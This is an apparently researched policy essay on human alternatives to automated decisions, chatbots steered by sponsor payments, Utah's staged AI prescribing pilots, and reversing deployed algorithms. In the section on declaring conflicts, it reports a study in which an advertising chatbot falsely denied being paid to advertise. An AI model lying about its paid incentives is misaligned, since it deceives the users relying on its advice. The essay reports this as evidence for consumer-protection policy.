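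Huq's proposal also does little for someone worried about the future. As the program improves, the hospital has less reason to employ people who can set a discharge date without it. A right to a human decision, if enough patients used it, would keep some of them employed. But a patient who uses that right and goes home on a worse date is certainly harmed, while the loss it guards against may never happen.

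The two rights can coexist. The hospital could test its program properly and still let Ruth choose a doctor, after telling her how often patients of the program and of the doctor come back. She would bear most of the risk of her choice. A prisoner who preferred a lenient parole board to an accurate program would also put other people at risk, so the case for letting him choose is weaker.

### Who pays for the person?

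The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1609 says that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". It adds that companies save money by replacing staff with chatbots, while customers lose time on problems that a person could have solved in five minutes. Requiring companies to provide a person would save customers some of that time but increase staffing costs, and companies would probably recover part of the increase through higher prices. Customers who never call would then pay a little more so that those with unusual problems can get help. This works much like insurance, since few people know in advance when they will need that help.

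Staffing costs depend heavily on how fast a person must answer. Suppose a shop normally gets 60 requests an hour and each agent handles six, so it needs ten agents. If it gets 240 requests in the hour after a big sale, it would need 40 agents to answer them all promptly, and 30 of them would have little to do on most days. Reason Foundation objected to the five-minute draft on similar grounds, arguing that the limits were too rigid. Under the final law, the shop can keep its ten agents and offer the other 180 customers an appointment. Three extra agents could handle those calls in a ten-hour day.

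Small companies would find it hard to provide a right to a human. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the think tank CERRE's recommendations for the Digital Fairness Act, warned against overburdening start-ups and small firms with such a right. California avoids this problem with its $500 million threshold, but that leaves customers of companies below it without the right.

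Some people gain from the cost. The Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored AB 1609 and described it as one of several new laws that protect workers from surveillance and replacement by AI. The union would have reason to support human service even where customers were happy with the chatbot, though that doesn't make the law bad for customers. Software companies are adjusting too. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk no longer charges businesses for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it cheaper for a business to hand a customer over to a human, but Zendesk also earns more when its chatbot finishes the conversation.

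In a hospital, much of the burden falls on other patients, because a doctor who is setting Ruth's date isn't treating them. If it takes 20 minutes to set a date by hand and 3% of 20,000 patients ask for this, the hospital needs 200 hours of a doctor's time a year, or about five working weeks. Setting every date by hand would take nearly 6,700 hours, the work of about four full-time doctors. Offering a human alternative to the few who want one therefore takes fairly little time, as long as the hospital still has a doctor who knows how to set dates. If 60 doctors shared those 600 requests, each would have only ten dates a year to practise on, so the hospital might do better to send them all to the same two doctors.

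## What protects people from systems tuned for profit?

Two doctors who set discharge dates by hand can't help Ruth when she is at home and asks an online pharmacy's chatbot what to take for her hip. Suppose the pharmacy stocks two brands of paracetamol that work equally well and need no prescription. A month's supply of one costs €3, while the other costs €15, and the maker of the more expensive brand pays the pharmacy €4 for each packet the chatbot sells. The chatbot recommends that brand as "popular with people recovering from hip surgery", which is true, but doesn't mention the payment or the cheaper brand.

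Ruth loses €12 a month and may never find out. Lawmakers have tried or proposed five kinds of remedy for such steering, which differ mainly in what someone has to prove.

| Remedy | What someone has to prove | Does it catch the painkiller? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and, under the EU's AI Act, significant harm | Probably not under the AI Act, because Ruth loses too little |
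| Disclosure of advertising | That the seller hid a payment that would matter to customers | Yes, but adding a label could make the same recommendation legal |
| Duty of loyalty | That the adviser put its own interests ahead of the user's | Yes, if the law imposes the duty on the pharmacy |
| Ban on paying for recommendations or refusals | The payment and its purpose | Only if the ban covers this product and this kind of payment |
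| Outside audit | That recommendations favour whoever pays | It can find the steering but can't stop it |

### Bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the test. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Its aim or effect must be to materially distort behaviour, and significant harm must be reasonably likely. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

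A regulator might persuade a court that hiding the cheaper packet was deceptive, but would struggle to show significant harm. Financial harm counts, but Ruth loses only €144 a year. If 50,000 customers each lost that much, the total would be €7.2 million, and the Act mentions harm to groups. No court seems to have decided whether many small losses can add up to significant harm.

The result could be different if the sponsored product were ibuprofen. Many patients take blood thinners after a hip operation, and adding ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely. The ban is aimed at cases like this, where a chatbot that hid the risk to make a sale could put Ruth back in hospital.

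The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets Article 5, but they don't bind the courts. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as banning purposefully manipulative techniques only if the company intends to cause significant harm. If so, the pharmacy could argue that it intended only to earn its €4. But that reading fits badly with the Act's wording. As quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the Act covers techniques used "with the objective or with the effect" of distorting behaviour.

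The proposed Digital Fairness Act would set a lower threshold. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would forbid traders from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Nobody would have to prove significant harm, so Ruth's €12 might be enough. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU.

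The proposal also blacklists 62 practices as always unfair, ten of them manipulative designs such as making a refusal look like the wrong choice (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). With a blacklist, regulators don't have to prove that each use of a listed practice was unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often forbade these designs already, but they spread anyway because regulators had to make a complex legal case each time. The Commission could add new designs to the list without waiting for a new law, a power that Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

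Another article would ban advertising based on profiles that use health data. If the pharmacy showed Ruth the sponsored brand because it had a record of her broken hip, the ban could apply even if the advertisement was honest and clearly labelled. If the chatbot only responded to the question she had just typed, that might not count as profiling. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's advertising article does not include it.

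### Telling people who paid

Disclosure rules require a company to tell people when a recommendation is an advertisement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, from 2015, says an advertisement is deceptive if its format misleads reasonable consumers about its nature or source and this is likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the product was bad.

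The statement predates modern chatbots, but its passage on search engines fits them well. The FTC says that people expect a search engine to rank results impartially by relevance, so a company that sells higher placement must say so clearly. Ruth would probably expect the same of a chatbot that recommends a painkiller. EU consumer law treats hidden advertising as misleading if it is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. The pharmacy's silence about the €4 could therefore break both US and EU rules.

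Labeling an advertisement doesn't always keep it from misleading people. In the 1960s the FTC considered a newspaper column that described local restaurants, their chefs and their cocktails but was really advertising. The FTC recommended the label "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type, but warned that some advertisements copy a news article so closely that the label is meaningless. A chatbot that uses the same friendly voice for its advice and its advertisements raises a similar problem.

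The AI policy that the FTC proposed in July 2026 is mostly about politics. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that it warns companies whose chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives". According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the policy rests on the theory that changing a model's outputs without telling users could break consumer law. The same theory could cover a chatbot that a company altered to favour a sponsor, though the 2015 statement already gives the FTC a more direct argument.

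The AI Act adds little on this point. Its transparency rules, which EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) dates to 2 August 2026, require that chatbot users be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, but that doesn't tell Ruth who is paying for the machine's advice.

### Does declaring a conflict help?

Labels don't help people who miss them, as many did in the chatbot advertising experiments. *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, also describes one participant who asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise and was told no. After finding the disclosure, the participant wrote, "It LIED to me". A false answer like that could make even a well-designed label ineffective.

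People can also notice a conflict of interest and still not allow for it enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The people they advised discounted the suggestions more, but not by enough, and earned less than people who didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, or felt freer to mislead someone they had warned.

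Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found that disclosing a conflict of interest can pressure people to follow an adviser's recommendation. People trusted the adviser less after the disclosure but were more likely to take the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure weakened when they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone else. Ruth may feel little need to spare a chatbot's feelings, so this effect could be smaller for software. The coin-jar problem could be just as bad, since a pharmacy can instruct its chatbot to praise the sponsored brand more strongly once a label is in place.

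Disclosure may work better on companies than on customers. In experiments that Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest turned it down more often if they had to disclose it. A pharmacy might give up the €4 to avoid printing "the maker pays us to recommend this" beside every answer. The most useful disclosure for Ruth would be that a €3 packet contains the same medicine. She could get much the same result by asking for the cheapest equivalent, if she knew to ask. That kind of request worked well in the flight-booking experiments.

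### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty requires an adviser to put the client's interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer must. If the pharmacy owed Ruth this duty, it couldn't recommend the more expensive packet to earn the commission, and a label alone wouldn't excuse doing so. Ruth or a regulator would have to show that the payment influenced the advice, though courts often make this easier by requiring an adviser who profited from a conflict of interest to justify the deal.

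Neither the EU nor US federal law imposes a general duty of loyalty on chatbots. Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closest. It covers software that can make contracts for a consumer, such as an AI agent that orders groceries. On first use, users would choose whether the agent needs their approval for every purchase, some purchases or none. But if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for approval whatever the user chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this requirement a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

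Article 26 would cover the painkiller purchase if the chatbot could place the order itself. The chatbot would have to disclose the €4 and wait for Ruth to agree. If it only recommended a brand and she pressed the "buy" button, Article 26 probably wouldn't apply. Even when it does apply, Ruth could approve the more expensive packet without learning about the cheaper one, so it is closer to a strong disclosure rule than to the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. It also excludes financial services, where bad advice can cost far more than €12.

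The law professor Jack Balkin argues that online companies that hold people's data should owe them duties like those that doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that depends on advertising can't easily serve both shareholders and users. Supporters can answer that doctors also need to make money. But a doctor can usually earn a living without taking commissions from drug companies, while the company behind a free chatbot may have no income except from advertisers.

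### Taking the payment away

Some laws forbid the payment itself. US law makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept money for recommending goods or services that a federal health programme covers. Prosecutors don't have to show that the payment harmed a patient or changed a prescription. That helps explain why they could act against Practice Fusion even though it was hard to prove what effect its opioid alert had. But the law wouldn't protect Ruth if she bought paracetamol in America with her own money.

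EU law restricts the benefits drug makers can give to people who prescribe or supply medicines, but does not rule out ordinary trade discounts. The maker might replace the €4 commission with a €4 discount on each packet. The pharmacy would have the same reason to push the more expensive brand, but there would be no separate payment for an investigator to find. Even without any deal, a shop often makes more on a €15 product than on a €3 one. Unlike a ban on commissions, a duty of loyalty would cover that ordinary profit too.

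Similar rules forbid some payments for refusing care. For example, US Medicare Advantage rules bar insurers from paying doctors to limit medically necessary care for a particular patient. But an insurer saves money every time it refuses care, even if it pays no one for the refusal, so no ban on payments can remove this conflict of interest.

Several US states have instead restricted who or what can refuse care. California allows only qualified professionals to refuse it on medical grounds, and requires software to consider the patient's own records rather than rely only on group data. Arizona requires a medical director to review such refusals individually. Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to let AI refuse care on its own. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making such a refusal "wholly or partly", though insurers can still use them for administrative work.

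Under these laws, a regulator has to find out who made the refusal and how, but doesn't have to prove a profit motive or an injury. The laws wouldn't apply to the painkiller case, because the chatbot isn't refusing to pay for anything. They also leave out many insured Americans, because state insurance law generally doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. Gene Lokken's family couldn't have used these laws against UnitedHealth. Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, so an algorithm's prediction can't be the only basis for ending someone's care.

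### Testing from outside

An auditor can test for steering without knowing what anyone intended. Suppose the auditor asks the pharmacy's chatbot for a painkiller 500 times with the commission recorded in its system and 500 times without it. If the chatbot recommends the more expensive brand 400 times in the first set and 150 times in the second, the commission has raised the rate from 30% to 80%. A single conversation couldn't show this, because a chatbot may sometimes recommend the more expensive brand by chance.

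The auditor needs access to the pharmacy's system to run this test. An outsider could count how often the chatbot picks the more expensive of two equivalent medicines, but wouldn't know which manufacturers were paying. There also needs to be a law that forbids the steering or requires a label, because otherwise the pharmacy can ignore the audit's findings.

Auditors can have conflicts of interest too, especially when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. In a randomised trial, other auditors were assigned to plants at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely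 to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. Regulators could arrange audits of chatbots in the same way, although a chatbot that changes with every update is harder to measure than a chimney's emissions.

### The case against strict rules

Persuasion and manipulation are hard to tell apart. A chatbot might remind Ruth every morning to take her blood thinner and describe what a clot could do to her. That plays on her fear, but it might save her life. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* quotes the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who says the two work through similar mechanisms and that "often, it's only after the fact" that people can distinguish them. If companies can't tell in advance what is legal, cautious ones may drop helpful reminders while others carry on selling.

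This objection is strong against a broad ban with a low threshold, such as Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. It also makes the AI Act's requirement of significant harm more reasonable, even though that requirement lets the painkiller through. The objection is weaker against rules about payment. A court can find out whether the pharmacy received €4 without a theory of manipulation, and a reminder to take a blood thinner needs no label if nobody paid for it. Courts also regularly apply vague standards such as negligence, and companies learn from decided cases.

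Compliance costs are another problem because they burden small firms most. A €200,000 audit would take 10% of the yearly revenue of a company with €2 million, but 0.0002% for one with €100 billion. Dolejš reports that the Digital Fairness Act's duties would apply to firms of every size, and that authorities would consider size only when setting penalties. The GDPR provides some evidence for this worry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and tended to drop the smaller ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated.

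Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes made in 2026 mostly provided more time. But most chatbots aren't in that category, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that they usually face minimal obligations under the Act. Lawmakers could limit mandatory audits to large companies and small ones that sell something dangerous. A small pharmacy that takes no commissions would have no payments to disclose, and could advertise that to people like Ruth.

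Rules can also make people do more work. Domínguez de Olazábal compares some of the proposed controls to cookie banners, which annoyed people so much that they became an argument for weakening privacy law. If Ruth's shopping agent asked her to approve a conflict of interest with every order, she might soon approve them all without reading. The provider could avoid the interruptions by charging her a subscription instead of taking commissions, but then she would pay for advice that used to be free. At €5 a month, the subscription would still leave her €7 better off than buying the more expensive painkiller did, provided she needed the advice every month.

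## Can decisions be handed over in steps that stay reversible?

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that an app from Nolla Health writes acne prescriptions for adults in Utah. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, about the price of Ruth's imagined €5 subscription. Doctors check every prescription at first and fewer later on.

In staged delegation, a system takes over more of a decision as it passes each test. If the stages work, people who like the first step needn't oppose it for fear of the last. The stages depend on reversibility, the practical ability to take a decision back from a machine, which includes having people who can still make it.

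### Utah's three stages

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes an app that analyses photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates an "acne severity score". The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. For the rest, it can choose only from a short list of preapproved skin treatments, and it can't prescribe pills.

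A Utah pilot hands prescribing over to an AI in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards each day. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

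Supporters can compare handing over decisions in steps to the way hospitals train doctors. A new doctor works under close supervision, then with less, and few people call that a slippery slope. If dermatologists had to check every acne cream forever, they would have less time for patients who might have skin cancer. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. The Utah Department of Commerce describes its 12-month pilots as a way to gather evidence before the state changes its laws permanently.

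A critic can reply that a trainee becomes one more person who can do the job, while a successful app may leave fewer people who can. The critic can also point to what Utah allowed before the acne pilot. In January 2026, the state was letting a company called Doctronic use AI only to renew prescriptions, and a human doctor still had to issue the first one, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* reports that Robert Steinbrook of the watchdog Public Citizen called that pilot a "dangerous first step". Nine months later, the state let Nolla's app issue first prescriptions.

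In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the AI refill pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every refill in the first stage. That didn't really answer the board's fear that the AI would later authorise refills without enough oversight. The state also said it could cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

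Some evidence counts against the slippery-slope fear. Utah's AI prescription refill pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. On 24 November, the state's AI office published a draft law that would limit such systems. Under the draft, checking a sample, or checking after the patient has received the output, would not count as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

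The acne pilot's second and third stages would both fail that test. A system like Nolla's could then operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Hospitals also couldn't require anyone to use a clinical AI tool as a condition of employment, payment or coverage. Legislators may still change or reject the draft.

### Which stopping rule would settle the argument?

The two sides can read the same schedule differently partly because it states more clearly when checks loosen than what would tighten them again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists measures for the refill pilot, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Either the office or the company may end the agreement at any time, for any reason, but this right doesn't oblige either of them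 to act when patients are getting the wrong drugs.

A stopping rule would create that obligation in advance. For the acne pilot, it might require a doctor to approve every prescription again if outside dermatologists find two serious errors in any 200 consecutive cases they check. This would continue until somebody had found and fixed the cause. The state would have to define a serious error beforehand, publish the count, and name who, if anyone, could waive the rule.

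If the stages are real tests, some pilots should fail them under such a rule and go back a stage. If the stages are a slippery slope, officials will waive the rule or redefine "serious" when a popular pilot breaks it. One pilot that never goes back proves little, since the company may have picked an easy task. After twenty pilots with published error counts, people could see whether the state had followed its own rules.

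The rule also depends on who counts the errors. In the refill pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals. The second review can only raise the approval rate, because no second doctor checks for bad renewals among those the first approved. The reviewers were also the company's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent review.

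Even good evidence can go out of date when a system changes. Doctors judged the AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it didn't renew, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be right, since a patient who can't renew a blood-pressure drug can come to harm. But the doctors reviewed decisions made under the old settings, so the company would need to repeat some of the testing.

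The amount of checking can also shrink. Under the agreement, doctors must review every decision for 1,000 patients in the second stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will instead sample 10% of cases, which would remove roughly 900 of the 1,000 reviews before that stage begins. The office is allowed to amend the plan in writing, so the change could be proper, but people who fear a slippery slope warn about small adjustments like this one.

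### What a sample can miss

Suppose 2% of the acne app's decisions are wrong, and a doctor checks 50 of them at random each week. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the doctor would find nothing wrong in more than one week out of three. The next table gives the chance of missing every error for larger samples and for a much rarer kind of mistake.

| Decisions checked | If 1 in 50 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
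|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |
| 200 | 2% | 82% |
| 500 | Less than 0.01% | 61% |

The first two stages should therefore catch common faults, but they could easily miss a rare and dangerous one, such as failing to ask a pregnant woman about her pregnancy before prescribing a cream she shouldn't use. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions have such an error, doctors would have to check about 3,000 decisions and find no such errors.

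Four weekly samples of 50 are as good as one sample of 200, but only if somebody combines the results and the company hasn't changed the app in the meantime. The table's figures are also right only if the doctor recognises every error she sees. If automation bias makes her miss half of them, the chance that she finds no errors in a sample of 50 rises from 36% to about 60%.

A rule can also be too strict. An app that is wrong 1% of the time might be better than many doctors, yet a random weekly sample of 50 decisions would include at least one error about 40% of the time. If one error were enough to stop the pilot, patients would keep losing a useful service. It would be better to count minor errors over several weeks and stop immediately only for dangerous ones.

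### Keeping the way back open

People need the ability to stop as well as a rule for when to stop. Utah's short list of treatments helps by limiting how much harm a mistake can do. A patient given the wrong cream will usually get sore skin or waste a few months, and can stop using it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its exemption outside its approved proposal. All parties must sign any amendment.

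A fixed scope fails when everyone who must approve a change wants to widen it. The state's AI office is supposed to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and companies want to offer more. Doctronic left injected drugs off its list for safety but hopes to add some later, including diabetes treatments. Each addition might look like a small, sensible step from the last. The state can also approve a second pilot with a different list, as it did with Nolla, without changing the first one's limits.

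With an expiry date, a system's supporters have to argue for continuing it instead of waiting for opponents to stop it. Utah's refill agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to another 12. Expiry dates usually fail through routine renewal. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, with 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 permanent, and it kept extending the other two. Those lapsed in 2020 when politicians couldn't agree on another extension, so expiry dates do sometimes work.

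By October 2027, some of Nolla's patients may have no other way to get acne treatment. That would be a real reason to renew the pilot, even if the error figures were poor. The state could weaken that reason by requiring the company to arrange in advance for a doctor to take over those patients if the pilot ends.

A staffed fallback can fail because it has too few people. The two doctors who set dates by hand at Ruth's hospital would normally handle fewer than two patients a day. If the hospital switched the program off, people would have to set dates for all 20,000 patients a year, or about 55 a day. At 20 minutes per patient, that would take 18 hours of work each day. The two doctors could train others and handle the hardest cases, but they couldn't replace the program by the next morning.

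The hospital could therefore have every doctor set discharge dates without the program on one day a month. With 60 doctors, each would get about 11 patients a year, which may be too few to keep up the skill. The Polish endoscopists did far more unaided examinations than that and still seemed to get worse. Managers might also schedule the simplest patients for that day, so doctors would get no practice with people like Ruth. If the program is better than the doctors, some patients will go home on a worse date for the sake of future patients, and the hospital should tell them so.

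Finally, somebody has to be able to switch the system off. A committee that meets every second month can't do this quickly, so it helps to name one person and a deputy. But that person has reasons to hesitate. If she stops the program and it turns out to be fine, everyone will know she caused the queue for beds, whereas the harm from letting it send patients home too early will be spread over many families, who may each think they were unlucky.

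Utah's draft law would let patients sue anyone with the practical ability to disable a system that acts before a clinician reviews it, as they can sue a doctor for malpractice. Whoever held the off switch would then have a strong reason to use it in time. But a hospital might try to avoid liability by leaving the switch with the software company. A planned shutdown every few months would help, because it would show that the hospital had a working switch and make using it seem less drastic.

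### Systems that governments withdrew

England dropped its exam-grading algorithm on 17 August 2020, four days after pupils received their A-level results. Hundreds of thousands of families had learned the results on the same morning, and pupils could compare them with what their teachers had expected. The government also had a replacement ready, since schools had already submitted teachers' grades for every pupil. With those grades, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before, and universities had to find extra places.

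The Dutch government's SyRI system was much less visible. It combined records such as work, benefits, tax and housing data to flag people who might be committing fraud, and officials used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Officials didn't automatically tell people they had been flagged. Campaign groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government kept the risk model secret and nobody could check it. The government didn't appeal.

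SyRI was easy to withdraw because officials had used it in only a handful of projects and inspectors could still investigate fraud in other ways. But the wider policy continued. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets certain groups of agencies pool and analyse personal data to fight crime and fraud.

The UK Home Office also withdrew a little-known system, software that had sorted visa applications into green, amber and red since 2015, partly by the applicant's nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court as discriminatory, and the Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a judge had ruled. Officials had made the final decisions all along, so they could keep deciding applications without it.

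These cases refute the strict claim that a government can never take back a decision it has handed to a machine. They are weaker evidence against the usual slippery-slope argument, which is only that going back becomes harder. All three withdrawals came within about six years, while people who could do the work were still in their jobs, and after critics had found something specific to attack.

Governments sometimes reverse failures that were not visible at first. The problem with the exam results was visible, but lawyers and campaigners had to bring the other two systems to light. Visibility isn't always enough to prompt a reversal, since Robodebt ran for years despite its victims' complaints. Courts, disclosure rules and groups with money to sue seem to matter as much as the size of the mistake. Nobody can count the faulty systems that have gone unnoticed, so the known withdrawals don't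 show how often governments correct their errors.

Unlike these cases, one at the US Naval Academy comes closer to testing the fear that people will be unable to give up a system that works well. The academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was so much better. It brought the training back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. It did this without a disaster forcing the change, and with help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the skill. The navy still navigates by satellite and keeps the stars as a backup. Ruth's hospital could likewise keep using its program for nearly every patient and still be able to return to doctors' judgment, as long as someone, even at another hospital, was still teaching doctors how to set a date.
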